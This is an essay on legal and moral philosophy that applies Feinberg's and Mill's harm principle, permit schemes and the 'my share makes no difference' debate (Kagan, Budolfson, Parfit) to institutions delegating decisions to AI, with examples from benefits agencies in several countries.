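# Accumulative harm and mass delegation of decisions to AI

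## The harm principle and the problem of harmless contributions

An accumulative harm is one that many similar acts produce together, although no single act is sufficient to produce it. Air pollution is the standard example. Exhaust from a million cars makes people ill, although exhaust from one car is usually assumed not to. Philosophers of law have asked what entitles the state to restrain each driver, when any driver could say with some truth that the air would be much the same without their car. The same question now arises about decisions that people and organisations hand over to AI systems.

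Suppose a public office that pays unemployment benefit replaces the caseworkers who decide claims with an AI system. The system makes no more mistakes than the caseworkers did, claimants get their money sooner, the staff move to other posts and the office spends less, so nobody is worse off. Now suppose that every other benefits office does the same, and so do the courts that hear appeals, the banks that lend and the ministries that draft the rules, all for equally good reasons. A rule that turns out to be unjust, or a policy that most voters have come to oppose, might then stay in force because nobody is left with the knowledge and the authority to change it.

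Writers on AI use the term "gradual disempowerment" for the loss of collective control that results when AI replaces human work and judgment in many small steps, without any sudden seizure of power. Collective control is people's shared ability, through their institutions, to make, contest and reverse the decisions that matter to them.

The case is awkward for anyone who would restrict liberty only to prevent harm to others. The first office to switch harmed nobody, and the hundredth may not have either. If the state may restrain only those whose own acts do harm, it has nobody to restrain, and the loss arrives anyway. If instead the state may restrain harmless acts whenever enough of them would add up to a harm, the principle protects much less liberty than its defenders have supposed, because nearly anything does harm if everybody does it. (A town in which everyone became a dentist would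 soon run out of food.)

### Mill's formula and Feinberg's

The classic statement of the harm principle is in *On Liberty* (1859), by the English philosopher John Stuart Mill. Mill held that society may exercise power over a person against his will only "to prevent harm to others". This power included both legal penalties and the pressure of public opinion. Mill thought a person's own good was a reason to argue or plead with him, but never to compel him. In the book's last chapter, he warns that although only damage to other people's interests can justify interference, such damage does not always justify it.

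The American philosopher Joel Feinberg gave the principle its most detailed modern defence in *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law*, published in four volumes between 1984 and 1990. The encyclopedia entry *The Limits of Law* quotes his formula in full, and it is more guarded than Mill's. Feinberg holds that there is "always a good reason in support of penal legislation" when the legislation would effectively prevent harm to people other than the person it restrains, and when probably no other means would be as effective without doing more damage to other values.

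For Feinberg, preventing harm is a good reason for prohibition, but other reasons can outweigh it, and he allowed one other good reason, the prevention of serious offence. His formula also requires legislators to compare a ban with the alternatives. A legislature that wanted to forbid AI systems from deciding loan applications would have to expect the ban to work and believe that no less burdensome measure, such as a duty to check the decisions, would work as well. The second condition is hard to meet when the activity is useful, as automated lending presumably is.

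The two formulas also differ on whether the restricted conduct must itself be likely to cause harm. Feinberg's is about what a piece of legislation would prevent. Mill also begins with the purpose of the interference, but a few sentences later he adds that the conduct to be deterred must be "calculated to produce evil to some one else", where "calculated" has its older sense of "likely". One organisation's switch to AI fails Mill's test, though a general rule against such switches might satisfy Feinberg's. Philosophers have based rival readings of the harm principle on this difference.

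The benefits office is an imperfect example because Mill wrote about society's dealings with the individual, and the office is part of the state. A minister can order it to keep its caseworkers without coercing any citizen, so the order violates no principle of liberty. The harm principle is more relevant to the bank, the private employer and the person who lets an AI system run their affairs. The benefits office is still useful as an example because its effects on the public are easy to see, but an argument for restraining it does not automatically apply to private parties.

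### Harm as a wrongful setback

So far, "harm" has had its ordinary meaning. Feinberg defines it more narrowly, as a setback to a person's interests that also wrongs that person.

In his earlier essay *Harm and Self-Interest*, Feinberg explains that a person has an interest in this sense, or a stake, in something when he stands to gain or lose by how it turns out. A strong wish is not enough, so a football fan who has placed no bet has no stake in his team's winning, even if he longs for it and is miserable when the team loses. Feinberg calls health and a sufficient income welfare interests, because people need them for almost any other goal. He calls the goals themselves, such as raising a family or writing a book, ulterior interests.

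Harm on this account is objective, so a person can suffer it without feeling it. In *Taming the Beast* (1985), a review of Feinberg's first volume, Henberg gives the example of a man whose reputation is damaged without his ever hearing about it. This matters for collective control because people could lose it years before they had occasion to use it.

Feinberg's definition of harm also requires a wrong. According to Henberg's summary, one person wrongs another in this sense only by violating the other's rights in a morally indefensible way. A professional tennis player who is defeated in an important match may lose a great deal of money and the best chance of her career, which sets back her interests. But if her opponent played by the rules, he did not wrong her, so the defeat is not a harm in Feinberg's sense. Mill had reached much the same conclusion about candidates who fail a competitive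 examination. He thought society owed them no protection from that kind of loss and should intervene only when the winners used force, fraud or treachery.

If some of the automated office's caseworkers had lost their jobs instead of moving to other posts, they would have suffered a serious setback. Under this definition, the office would have harmed them only if it had also violated their rights, for instance by breaking a contract. But when the system refuses a claimant money that the law entitles her to, she suffers a setback and is very probably wronged as well.

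Real benefits offices are more complicated than the imagined one. South Africa's social security agency relied on an automated system to vet applications for a relief grant launched in 2020. The country's High Court found the vetting unconstitutional and invalid, as the legal scholar Mark Gaffley recounts in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). The government has appealed. If the court was right, the agency wronged its own applicants, and the harm principle applies without considering accumulation. The case also shows that correction depends on someone bringing a challenge, here a think tank and a campaign group, and on a court that is able and willing to hear it.

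New Zealand is harder to classify. In May 2026 its parliament widened the Ministry of Social Development's power to let automated systems make decisions about benefits, and officials defended the practice as a "no-brainer", according to the Otago Daily Times' *Using AI for benefit decisions a 'no-brainer'* (2026). The ministry said that the change would not involve generative AI. Oliver (2026) reported in *What's going on at the MSD?* that by August the ministry had made two major errors that cost people payments. He attributed the later one to a "rushed law change", which is not evidence against automated decisions as such, but the errors make the ministry a poor example of an office where everything goes well. Still, the choice may well look like a "no-brainer" from inside a single office with its own budget and backlog.

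Feinberg's requirement that harm involve a wrong makes the original puzzle harder. Suppose that a thousand institutions each automated their decisions without injuring anyone, but together set back everybody's interest in being able to correct those decisions. This counts as harm only if somebody wronged somebody, and it is not obvious who did. Feinberg accepts that people can invade an interest "singly or in groups and organizations", but institutions that never consulted one another only weakly qualify as a group. He knew of the difficulty. *Harm to Others* (Feinberg, 1984), the volume that Henberg reviewed, analyses accumulative harm at some length, and readers usually take Feinberg to favour rationed permits over a blanket ban for air pollution.

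*The Limits of Law* sets out a broader worry about the definition. If a setback counts as a harm only when it is also a wrong, perhaps the wrong alone justifies coercion and "harm" adds little. A critic who thinks so can ask why wrongs that harm nobody should not also be grounds for coercion. In practice, two people may agree on every fact about what mass automation would do and still disagree about whether it harms anyone, because they disagree about what people have a right to.

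### Forms of restriction

Feinberg's formula concerns criminal legislation, but a state also has gentler instruments. If a bank lets an AI system decide its loans, the state could make the practice a crime. It could instead require a licence, and if it also capped total automated lending, each licence would permit a limited share. It could tax each automated decision and let the bank choose whether to automate. Or it could impose a duty of review, allowing the bank to use the system only if a competent person checks its decisions.

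How much criminal bans differ in principle from other legal measures, such as injunctions and taxes, is disputed. Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, points out that a court injunction also coerces, and that a tax can in effect force people to give up an activity. Feinberg replied that criminal punishment, with its official condemnation and usually the threat of prison, is so much more coercive that it differs in kind. He never accepted a person's own good as a reason for criminal prohibition, but he did accept it as a reason for shaping tax policy, so a liberal government might tax cigarettes partly to discourage smoking. By the same logic, a case against automated lending that is too weak to support a criminal ban might still support a tax or a duty of review.

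In *On Liberty*, Mill argued that taxing drink solely to make it harder to get differs from prohibition only in degree, because every price increase is a ban for those who cannot pay it. He accepted taxing drink for revenue. A high tax on automated decisions would have the same uneven effect, shutting out small lenders while large ones paid it and continued as before.

Mill was willing to confine the sale of drink to people of known good conduct and to withdraw the licence of a seller whose premises caused disorder. He rejected any limit on the number of beer-houses that was meant to reduce temptation, because he thought it treated working people as children. He was objecting to protecting drinkers from themselves rather than to rationing as such, so his argument does not obviously apply to a cap meant to protect third parties.

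Mill comes closest to a duty of review in his discussion of poisons, which can be used innocently or to commit murder. He approved of warning labels and of a register in which the seller records the time of sale, the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose. He opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, since this would make the article always expensive and sometimes impossible to get. A duty to review AI decisions could resemble the register or the certificate. A bank that has to keep records and check a sample of its loan refusals would lose little of what it saves by using AI. If a loan officer has to work through every application afresh, most of that saving disappears, and the duty comes close to prohibiting the use of AI.

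### What counts as delegation

Here, delegation means handing a decision to an AI system so that no human makes it or effectively reviews it. Of the three ways of using AI in an office described below, only the last is delegation.

- **AI advises.** The Swedish Social Insurance Agency uses a system called SAMU to help its staff find the relevant passages in medical certificates when they assess claims for sickness or activity compensation. A person still decides the claim. Enqvist (2024), in *Svarta lådor och blinda fläckar?* ("Black boxes and blind spots?"), examines how such help might affect the thoroughness of the assessment, which is a fair concern, since a caseworker who reads only what the system has picked out has given up part of the judgment.
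- **AI decides under effective review.** The system reaches a decision, and a person with enough time, information and authority to overturn it looks at it before it becomes final.
- **AI decides alone.** The decision takes effect without anyone having considered it.

The word "effective" matters most. An official who approves several hundred decisions an hour is reviewing them in name only, and the office has delegated those decisions regardless of its written procedures. Advice can also become delegation if the caseworker always accepts it.

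Benefits agencies were deciding some claims without human involvement before modern AI entered the discussion. Nav, the Norwegian welfare agency, automatically decides some applications for child benefit, unemployment benefit, retirement pensions and other benefits. Its software checks each application against the criteria in the law, then grants it, refuses it in whole or in part, or passes it to a caseworker. Kela, the Finnish social insurance institution, also refuses some claims automatically, for example when an applicant for social assistance has not sent in bank statements. These systems apply fixed rules and are very different from an AI system that weighs evidence, but the human's place in the process is the same.

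Nav's applicants also have the right to a caseworker's assessment, an explanation, and an appeal or objection. These rights provide effective review when an applicant contests a refusal, because a person then looks at the case again. Uncontested refusals stand as the software made them, so by the definition above Nav has delegated only those refusals. The right to a caseworker protects applicants only while the agency employs people who know how to assess a claim, and an agency that automates most of its claims has less and less reason to train them.

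## What Feinberg says about accumulative harms

A welfare agency that automates refusals could lose its ability to assess claims by hand. The loss would happen over many thousands of decisions, each of which would leave the agency almost exactly as competent as before. Feinberg analysed harms of this kind in *Harm to Others*, with cars and factories in mind.

Kernohan (1995), in *Rights against Polluters*, reports Feinberg's definition of accumulative harm, which depends on the word "sufficient". One drive is not sufficient to make the air unhealthy, but it might still make the air very slightly worse, or push the total past some limit. Feinberg goes further than his definition and treats such single acts as harmless until the total reaches a threshold, the amount of an activity below which it does no harm and above which it does. His case for permits relies on this stronger claim, which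 philosophers dispute.

An accumulative harm need not be public. If a thousand strangers each telephone the same man once during one night, no single call ruins his sleep, but together they do, and he is the only victim. A public harm can also have a single cause, as when a factory poisons a town's water supply with one spill. Pollution is often both public and accumulative, and Kernohan thinks the combination makes it hard to deal with. He holds that the language of rights is adequate for justifying a remedy when there is only one polluter, but not when there are many and everyone breathes the result. A loss of collective control would also be both public and accumulative.

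### Aggregative, imitative and competitive harm

Feinberg treats accumulation in one of his "mediating maxims", guidelines that help a legislature apply the harm principle to complicated cases. In *Harm to Self*, the third volume of his series, Feinberg (1986) explains that he needed them because the bare principle is so vague that there may be no way to tell how it applies to minor harms, moderately probable harms, or harms that the state can prevent only by harming somebody else. Some of the maxims are rules of fairness, others concern risk, and one is the old legal rule that the law does not concern itself with trifles. Feinberg concedes that once the maxims are in place, the harm principle is neither factually simple nor morally neutral.

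People most often confuse accumulative harm with aggregative harm, which comes from a kind of activity that is harmful in general, although many or most instances of it are harmless. Feinberg's examples are drinking alcohol and possessing firearms. Most handguns never hurt anyone, but a few are used to kill. Letting everybody own one increases the total harm, but a complete ban also takes guns away from people who would have done no damage with them and perhaps some good.

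We can tell the two apart by asking which acts did the damage. After a shooting, the police can often identify the gun, and the owners of all the other guns in town had nothing to do with it. Nobody can identify the car that gave a child asthma, even with perfect information, because no one car did. Another difference is that a gun is as deadly in a town with only one gun as in a town with ten thousand, whereas a car's exhaust does harm, or at any rate serious harm, only in combination with exhaust from other cars.

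A licence therefore has a different purpose in each case. A gun licence is meant to keep guns from dangerous owners, and if the state could do that perfectly, it would have no reason to limit how many harmless people owned one. With exhaust, there are no dangerous individuals to exclude, so a licence helps only if it limits the quantity. Speed limits are more like gun licences. Duff and Marshall (2015), in *‘Abstract Endangerment’, Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation*, point out that strict speed limits plausibly reduce the harm from road accidents, but also make criminals of some drivers whose own conduct is not harmful. If the state could identify dangerous drivers perfectly, it could do without speed limits, but it would still have to limit the quantity of exhaust.

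The vocabulary has encouraged confusion between aggregative and accumulative harms. Some later writers use "essentially aggregative harm" for what Feinberg calls accumulative harm, and Feinberg remarks in *Harm to Self* that self-inflicted deaths are a public burden "in the aggregate", meaning only that many small burdens add up. The chapters of *Harm to Others* separate the two more clearly. Feinberg discusses aggregative harms in the chapter on assessing and comparing harms, shortly after magnitude and probability, and accumulative harms in the next chapter, on imputing harms fairly. Guns are an example of aggregative harm, and a legislature considering them has to estimate how often they kill and what good they do. When the harm is accumulative, as with exhaust, the legislature may know the size of the damage and still not know whom to hold responsible.

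An automated benefits office could cause both aggregative and accumulative harm. If its system wrongly refused one claim in fifty, the harm would be aggregative, since the other forty-nine decisions would be fine and a careful auditor could find the bad one. If the staff gradually lost the ability to judge claims, the harm would be accumulative. The auditor would not find it in any file, and it could continue even if the system stopped making errors.

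Imitative harm occurs when people copy someone's action and the copying does damage. A professional might perform a dangerous stunt safely on film, and teenagers might break their necks attempting it. Feinberg discusses imitative harm in the same chapter as accumulation because both raise the question of whether a harm can fairly be attributed to someone. But imitative harm requires later actors to have seen and followed the first, whereas exhaust accumulates even if no driver has noticed another car. The two can also occur together. If a bank automates its lending because a rival did well from doing so, the rival has both contributed to the total and prompted the bank's contribution.

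Competitive harm is what the losers of a contest suffer, as the defeated tennis player did. Feinberg means setbacks to an interest in coming out ahead of other people, such as by winning or being first. A bank that keeps its loan officers and loses customers to a cheaper automated rival has suffered this kind of setback. Even if the rival competed fairly, the loss may be an important cause of further automation, because a lender that fears such losses has a strong reason to automate even if its managers regret where the industry is going.

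### The argument for permits

For both aggregative and accumulative harms, Feinberg wanted practical rules of regulation that avoid the extremes he calls blanket permission and blanket prohibition. The argument that permits are the right middle course for accumulative harms is as follows.

1. Below the threshold, the activity harms nobody and does some good.
2. A total ban would prevent the harm, but would also destroy the harmless and useful part of the activity.
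3. Without any restriction, contributors who each have a good reason to act push the total over the threshold.
4. The state should therefore cap the total at or below the threshold.
5. It should divide the capped total among the contributors by rules that are fair and efficient.
6. A contributor who then exceeds their share acts wrongly, and the state may penalise them for it.

The last two steps stay close to Feinberg's own words. *The Unifying Role of Harm in Environmental Law* (Lin 2006) quotes a passage from *Harm to Others* about industrial pollution. Feinberg says there that "wrongful" has to mean unlawful under a regulatory agency's rules for allocating permits, and that those rules must meet specified requirements of "fairness and efficiency". He also denies that driving a car, generating electricity or refining copper is inherently wrongful, which agrees with the opening claim that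 the activity is innocent in itself.

Feinberg's complaint against bans is explicitly about aggregative harms, but extending it to accumulative harms is a small step because he rejects blanket prohibition for both. Attributing a cap to him takes more inference. Permits can keep a lake clean only if someone limits the total pollution they allow, so an agency that allocates them presumably has a fixed total to allocate. But Feinberg's remark is about what makes polluting wrongful, and it doesn't explain how the agency should set that total.

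His general formula for the harm principle also supports this preference, because it favours a less burdensome measure that would work equally well. If a cap would prevent the harm as reliably as a ban and leave half the industry running, the formula does not support the ban.

The weak point in the formula is the phrase "equally well", because a cap can be harder to enforce than a ban. An inspector who finds any waste coming out of a factory's pipe knows that the owner is breaking a ban, but to enforce a cap she has to measure the flow from every pipe all year. If she cannot, the cap may go unenforced, and a ban could then satisfy the formula after all. Feinberg acknowledged that, for aggregative harms, licensing often has severe difficulties of its own.

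### A lake and two hundred factories

Suppose a lake can absorb 1,000 tonnes of a certain waste each year without harm to the people who fish in it and drink from it. The 200 factories around the lake each discharge 10 tonnes a year into it. The lake receives 2,000 tonnes, twice what it can safely absorb, and people fall ill.

| Arrangement | Factories discharging | Tonnes a year | Compared with the 1,000-tonne threshold |
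|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 200 | 2,000 | 1,000 over |
| One factory stops alone | 199 | 1,990 | 990 over |
| Total ban | 0 | 0 | 1,000 unused |
| 200 half-permits of 5 tonnes | 200 | 1,000 | at the threshold |
| 100 full permits of 10 tonnes | 100 | 1,000 | at the threshold |

If one owner stops alone, she gives up her business and the lake is still 990 tonnes over the threshold. A hundred factories would have to stop to make the water safe, so each of their owners could reason that her sacrifice would be wasted unless the other ninety-nine made it too. On Feinberg's account she would be right, though it is contested whether ten tonnes make a difference. Appeals to conscience are therefore a poor remedy. A rule that binds all 200 owners gives each some assurance that the others will cut back too.

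The ban makes the lake safe, but it closes factories that together could have discharged 1,000 tonnes a year without hurting anyone. Some local people may prefer a lake with no waste at all. On Feinberg's account, a strong wish of that kind is not yet an interest, so frustrating it is not yet a harm. A hotel whose guests come for the clear water has a stronger complaint, and if there were enough such hotels, the harmless total would be lower than 1,000 tonnes.

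Either permit scheme brings the total to exactly 1,000 tonnes, so the choice between them matters to the factory owners but not to the fishermen. Half-permits treat all the owners alike, which is attractive if a factory can run at half output or clean half its waste. If the furnaces must run at full load or not at all, 200 half-permits will close every factory and damage the industry as much as the ban would. A hundred full permits would keep a hundred furnaces running and shut the rest.

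A cap set exactly at the threshold leaves no room for error. If one holder of a half-permit goes back to discharging 10 tonnes, the total rises to 1,005. An agency is also unlikely to know the threshold to the nearest tonne, so a careful one might set the cap at 900 tonnes and allow each factory 4.5. Eighteen owners could then cheat by returning to 10 tonnes each without harming the lake, since the total would be 999.

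### Why exceeding a share is wrong

In Feinberg's sense of harm, many independent contributors do harm only if something makes their conduct wrongful. For pollution, he says that regulation does this. Before a regulator issues permits, "no prior standard of wrongfulness exists". Once it has limited each factory to 5 tonnes, an owner who discharges 10 tonnes acts wrongly, although the same discharge was innocent a year earlier. Driving on the left is wrong in much the same way in countries where the law requires everyone to keep to the right.

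This account explains well why the state may punish the owner who exceeds her share, but less well why the state may set up the agency in the first place. If nobody wronged the fishermen before there were permits, then their interests were set back but they were not harmed in Feinberg's strict sense, and the harm principle gave no reason to issue any permits. The argument is circular, because it needs a wrongful setback to justify the permits that are supposed to make the excess wrongful.

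Lin would avoid the circularity by dropping the requirement that someone be wronged. He thinks Feinberg included it because Feinberg was writing about criminal law, where the state condemns people as well as restraining them. Most environmental law is civil, and for that purpose Lin counts setbacks to people's significant interests as harm whether or not anyone acted wrongly. His example is a power plant that has the most advanced controls available and keeps its emissions within its permit, but whose emissions may still harm the people who live nearby. Under Feinberg's stricter definition, such a plant presumably wrongs nobody, so its neighbours' illness would not count as harm. Lin's usage is closer to what most people would say about the neighbours.

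Kernohan reaches a similar position through the theory of rights. He argues that neither the will theory, which he takes from H. L. A. Hart, nor the interest theories of David Lyons and Joseph Raz can justify protecting people from harms that are both public and accumulative. If he is right, we cannot save Feinberg's definition by saying that the fishermen had a right to clean water all along and that the factory owners were violating it before any agency existed. He concludes that pollution regulation should aim to prevent harm to people's interests and should not try to rest on their rights.

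A defender of Feinberg can reply that the fishermen's right holds against the owners as a group. This is more believable for a lake than for the institutions that hand decisions to AI. The owners discharge the same waste into the same water and could all meet in one place. A court, a bank and a ministry that automate for their own separate reasons have much less in common, so they are harder to see as a single wrongdoer.

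The simplest repair is probably to say that a serious setback to people's interests is enough to justify making a rule, and that breaking a fair rule is the wrong that justifies punishment. This keeps most of what Feinberg wanted, including his reluctance to punish people who have done nothing wrong. But it gives up his insistence that only wrongful setbacks count for the harm principle, and anyone who applies his permit argument to a new kind of case should acknowledge that.

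Even then, the eighteen cheats remain a difficult case. They take an unfair advantage over the owners who kept to 4.5 tonnes, so they act wrongly, but the lake is still safe and the fishermen have lost nothing. Feinberg's formula covers the cheats, because a cap that the state did not enforce would soon fail. But Duff and Marshall observe that his later discussion concentrates on whether the conduct itself is harmful, and it is much less clear that the cheats' conduct is.

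### Where Feinberg would prohibit

There is firm evidence that Feinberg preferred permits to a ban for industrial pollution, since he names permits and ties the meaning of "wrongful" to them. For accumulative harms in general, he commits only to avoiding both extremes. In *Harm to Self*, he describes a case of accumulation in which he is ready to prohibit the conduct and does not mention permits.

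Feinberg's case begins with a besieged frontier garrison that needs every one of its defenders. During the attack, one of them becomes bored and depressed and announces that he is going off to kill himself, since his life is his own. Feinberg replies that the man's decision is everybody's business, because the fight is so close that losing one person may decide it. In those circumstances, he says, failing to help is no different from doing harm.

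Feinberg then supposes that people in a larger society withdraw one by one into lives of drugged contentment. If a hundred or even ten thousand people do this and support themselves, he regards it as nobody else's concern. If a tenth of the population did it, they would be living off the others, and serious public harm would be near. If half did, the rest might be unable to keep a community going. He calls the danger point the "garrison threshold". The closer a society comes to it, the more weight the harm principle has, until the state may "emphatically" prohibit any further withdrawals. Feinberg uses the percentages as illustrations and offers no evidence for them.

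With the word "further", Feinberg describes a cap under which people may withdraw freely until the safe number is reached, and after that no one else may. He does not say that the state should have banned the first hundred or should now call them back, and he does not try to share the safe number fairly. Such a cap is simple to run, but a latecomer could fairly object that her wish to withdraw is no worse than that of the people who withdrew earlier. In the garrison, the safe number is zero, so there is nothing to share and a cap has the same effect as a ban.

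Feinberg does not think small costs justify restraint merely because they add up. He imagines fifty thousand people a year dying by their own choice or through recklessness about their own safety, which costs the public millions in lost taxes, death benefits and ambulances. He calls this a considerable public inconvenience, but assumes that an individual's share in such costs is usually too trivial to justify, by itself, any burdensome restriction. He reaches a different conclusion in the garrison cases because the withdrawals threaten something the others cannot do without.

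Feinberg takes a similar view of small harms in general. Lin quotes his view that "bare minimal invasions of interest" just above the threshold of harm are not proper objects of legal coercion. If the lake received 1,001 tonnes and a few anglers caught slightly fewer fish, Feinberg would probably oppose state interference with the factories. But the maxim makes sense only if the legislature applies it to the combined damage, since otherwise every owner around the lake could cite it to defend her own 10 tonnes.

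Permits therefore suit an activity that is useful, has a safe level well above zero, and can be measured. Copper refining can meet those conditions. Leaving a garrison under attack does not, because it has no safe level well above zero. Delegation to AI partly resembles both cases. It is useful, like refining copper, but it threatens to take away human effort and judgment, which is closer to what the garrison loses when a defender leaves.

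### Who gets the permits

In the passage on pollution, Feinberg says that the rules for allocating permits should be fair and efficient, without ranking the two requirements. In his view, the harm principle does not determine who should get a permit. The need to protect the fishermen does not explain why one owner has a permit and her neighbour does not, because the fishermen are equally safe whichever of them has it. Lin quotes an earlier article by Kernohan, from 1993, which likewise says that considerations of justice and efficiency have to determine which particular duties the state imposes.

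The two requirements can conflict. Suppose that 100 of the 200 factories around the lake can clean up their waste for £100 a tonne and the other 100 for £300. Under half-permits every factory removes 5 tonnes, which costs each cheap factory £500 and each expensive one £1,500, or £200,000 in all. If the agency instead gives full permits to the expensive factories and none to the others, each cheap factory removes all 10 of its tonnes at a cost of £1,000. The lake is just as clean and the total bill falls to £100,000, but the owners who happen to have lower cleanup costs now pay all of it.

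If the owners may sell their permits, the agency can avoid some of the conflict. It gives every factory a half-permit, and each factory with low cleaning costs sells its 5 tonnes to one with high costs at, say, £200 a tonne. The seller spends £1,000 on cleaning and gets £1,000 back. The buyer pays £1,000 for the permit instead of £1,500 for cleaning. Each owner is £500 better off than under half-permits without trade, and the total cleaning bill is again £100,000. The trade works because a tonne does the same harm whichever factory emits it. Where contributions differ in kind, or where it matters who makes them, the agency could not let owners trade permits so freely.

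Trade does not settle who should get the permits initially. Giving them to the existing factories protects the investments that the owners made when discharging was lawful, but it also rewards those owners for polluting the lake first. An auction would raise money for the public but favour whoever has the most to spend. Equal shares stop looking fair when a 201st factory applies, because the agency must either turn it away or take a little from each of the 200 owners who planned on keeping their full share.

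## Whether one contribution makes a difference

The argument for permits assumes that each contribution is harmless until the total reaches the threshold, and that an owner who closes her factory while everyone else carries on does nothing to help the lake. Both assumptions are versions of the excuse "my share makes no difference", which people use for three kinds of harm.

- **Triggered harm.** Most contributions do nothing, but one of them crosses a limit and sets off the harm. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, describes a village that can take a certain number of fish from its lake without damaging the stock. Nobody knows the number, and if the villagers exceed it the stock collapses.
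- **Imperceptible increments.** Each contribution adds a little to some physical quantity, such as the soot in the air, but nobody can notice so small a change. When enough people contribute, the sky turns grey.
- **Overdetermined harm.** More than enough people contribute, so the harm would occur even if any one of them stopped. If two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither could have saved him by holding his fire.

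Philosophers have discussed these cases mainly as a test of consequentialism, the view that only the consequences of an act make it right or wrong. If no single polluter makes anything worse, a consequentialist seems unable to criticise any of them, although pollution is the sort of result that consequentialists care about. Feinberg asked instead what the state may restrict. But if single contributions do harm or risk it, a legislature may be able to restrict them under the ordinary harm principle, without a special account of accumulation.

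### Expected harm

Kagan thinks the excuse that one contribution makes no difference fails, and his main example is buying a chicken at a supermarket. Suppose the butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most purchases then have no effect on how many chickens the farms raise, but one in 25 leads a farm to raise and kill 25 more. A shopper who does not know how many the butcher has sold therefore has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 deaths. The expected effect of buying one chicken is 1/25 × 25 = 1 death, the same as if the butcher ordered a replacement after every sale.

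An act's expected effect is the sum of its possible effects, each multiplied by its probability. Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, gives an example that supports judging acts this way, even when an act will probably turn out to have done nothing. Ten miners are trapped together by rising water, and they are equally likely to be in either of two shafts. Closing the first floodgate saves all ten if they are in one shaft and none if they are in the other, and closing the second does the reverse. Closing the third saves nine wherever they are. The rescuers should close the third gate, although they know that one of the others would save all ten, because closing either of those would save only five in expectation.

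Kagan then corrects his first description of the shop, in which the 25th customer was the one who mattered. If exactly 25 people buy a chicken that day, any one of them could have prevented the order by staying at home. But if 67 people buy one, none of them could have changed the order, because the butcher orders two crates whether he sells 66 or 67. So each shopper risks being part of a total that is an exact multiple of 25.

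We can put this more generally. One contribution makes a difference only if the other contributions come to exactly one short of a threshold, so

expected harm of one contribution = the sum, over all thresholds, of (probability that the others are one short of that threshold) × (extra harm from crossing it).

In Kagan's shop, every T purchases trigger a new order, for which T chickens are killed. Each purchase has a 1/T chance of triggering the order, so its expected harm is 1/T × T, or one chicken. The shopper doesn't need to know whether the butcher orders in batches of 25 or 144, because the result is the same.

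The result assumes that the size of each order matches the number of sales that triggers it, which is plausible for a butcher who wants neither empty shelves nor rotting stock. It also assumes that the shopper has no information about where the day's total will fall. To conclude that she should not buy the chicken, Kagan must further assume that its suffering outweighs her pleasure in eating it. If a reliable informant proved to her that exactly 66 other people would buy chickens today, her purchase would have an expected harm of zero, and Kagan would not object to it unless it encouraged other people to eat chicken.

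Wherever many acts together do harm, we should expect thresholds of some kind. Allan Gibbard pointed out that the combined effect of a series of acts is the sum of what each adds to those before it. If that sum is a disaster, at least one of the acts must have made things worse. But a contributor cannot infer from this how likely her own act is to be one of those that did.

### Slack

Budolfson (2018) argues in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* that the chance of making a difference can be far smaller than Kagan's formula implies. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts in his basement at the start of every month. For many years Richard has sold between 14,000 and 16,000 a month, and a neighbour burns the rest in a stove. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month.

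So the 18,001st sale crosses a threshold and adds 5,000 shirts. A single purchase would need a 1 in 5,000 chance of crossing the threshold to have an expected effect of one shirt. Anybody who knows Richard's sales record can see the chance is much lower. If it were one in ten million, the expected effect would be 0.0005 of a shirt. Budolfson thinks meat-eaters are in a similar position, because the supply chain between the shop and the farm has a lot of waste and slack.

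He also draws out an awkward implication for consequentialists. If factory farmers deliberately bred and wasted more animals so that no single purchase could affect production, they would be behaving worse, but a consequentialist would have less reason to object to buying their meat.

Slack can also raise the expected effect. Suppose that Richard has an unusually good month, and a buyer knows only that sales will fall in a range of 1,000 equally likely totals around 18,000. She has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing 5,000 extra shirts, so her expected effect is five shirts, five times what Kagan's formula would predict. Budolfson has shown that the expected effect of one act need not equal the average, and arithmetic that assumes total ignorance is a poor guide for people who have some information. How far the expected and average effects differ in a real industry is an empirical question.

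Barry and Øverland, in *Individual responsibility for carbon emissions*, find Kagan's argument more plausible for markets than for the environment. A shop that orders far too much loses money, so it has an incentive to keep its orders close to its sales. Nothing similar keeps the number of polluters close to the number needed to do the damage, and the total may far exceed it.

### The harmless torturers

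All of this applies to harms with thresholds. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit described a case that seems to have no threshold. At first, each of a thousand torturers has his own victim and turns up the current on that victim's machine a thousand times, in tiny steps. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns up the current by one step on all thousand machines. The victims end up in as much agony as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

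Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, traces the puzzle to four claims that are all plausible but cannot all be true:

1. Whether an act is wrong depends only on its own consequences, holding fixed what everybody else does.
2. For an act to be wrong, its consequences must include harm, or expected harm, that somebody experiences.
3. In some cases no single act changes what anybody experiences, although all the acts together cause great suffering.
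4. Every act that contributes to the suffering is wrong.

Parfit offers two solutions. One is to reject the claim that an act that harms nobody can't be wrong, because it may be wrong as part of a set of acts that together harm people. The other is to reject the claim that pain can't get worse unless the sufferer notices. On this second view, each torturer in his example adds a thousandth of an agony to each of a thousand people, which is as much suffering as he used to inflict on one person.

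Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, agrees that we should not ignore imperceptible effects, but thinks that Parfit oversimplifies the problem. Parfit writes almost entirely about pain, but a person can breathe in a dangerous chemical and feel nothing. He also stipulates that all the torturers are at work. In real cases we often don't know whether the other acts in the set have taken place, and each contributor can say that they have not. She cites the roughly 400,000 American servicemen exposed to fallout from nuclear tests between 1951 and 1962. The government argued in its defence that the further exposures needed to cause perceptible harm had not occurred, and by her account the courts had awarded benefits to only ten men. She adds that a group's clear responsibility for something does not establish that each member is responsible, or for what share.

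She proposes instead that an increase in risk is itself a harm. She quotes an official estimate that one rad of radiation causes about 0.0002 cancers. At that rate, exposing 5,000 people to one rad each would cause about one cancer, although nobody would feel anything at the time. Similarly, a torturer whose button has no noticeable effect still brings his victim closer to the point where the pain begins, and so makes pain more likely.

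This argument works well for radiation if each dose carries its own risk. It is less convincing when there is a sharp threshold and everyone knows the total will stay well below it. One more contribution then brings the total closer to the threshold without raising anyone's risk.

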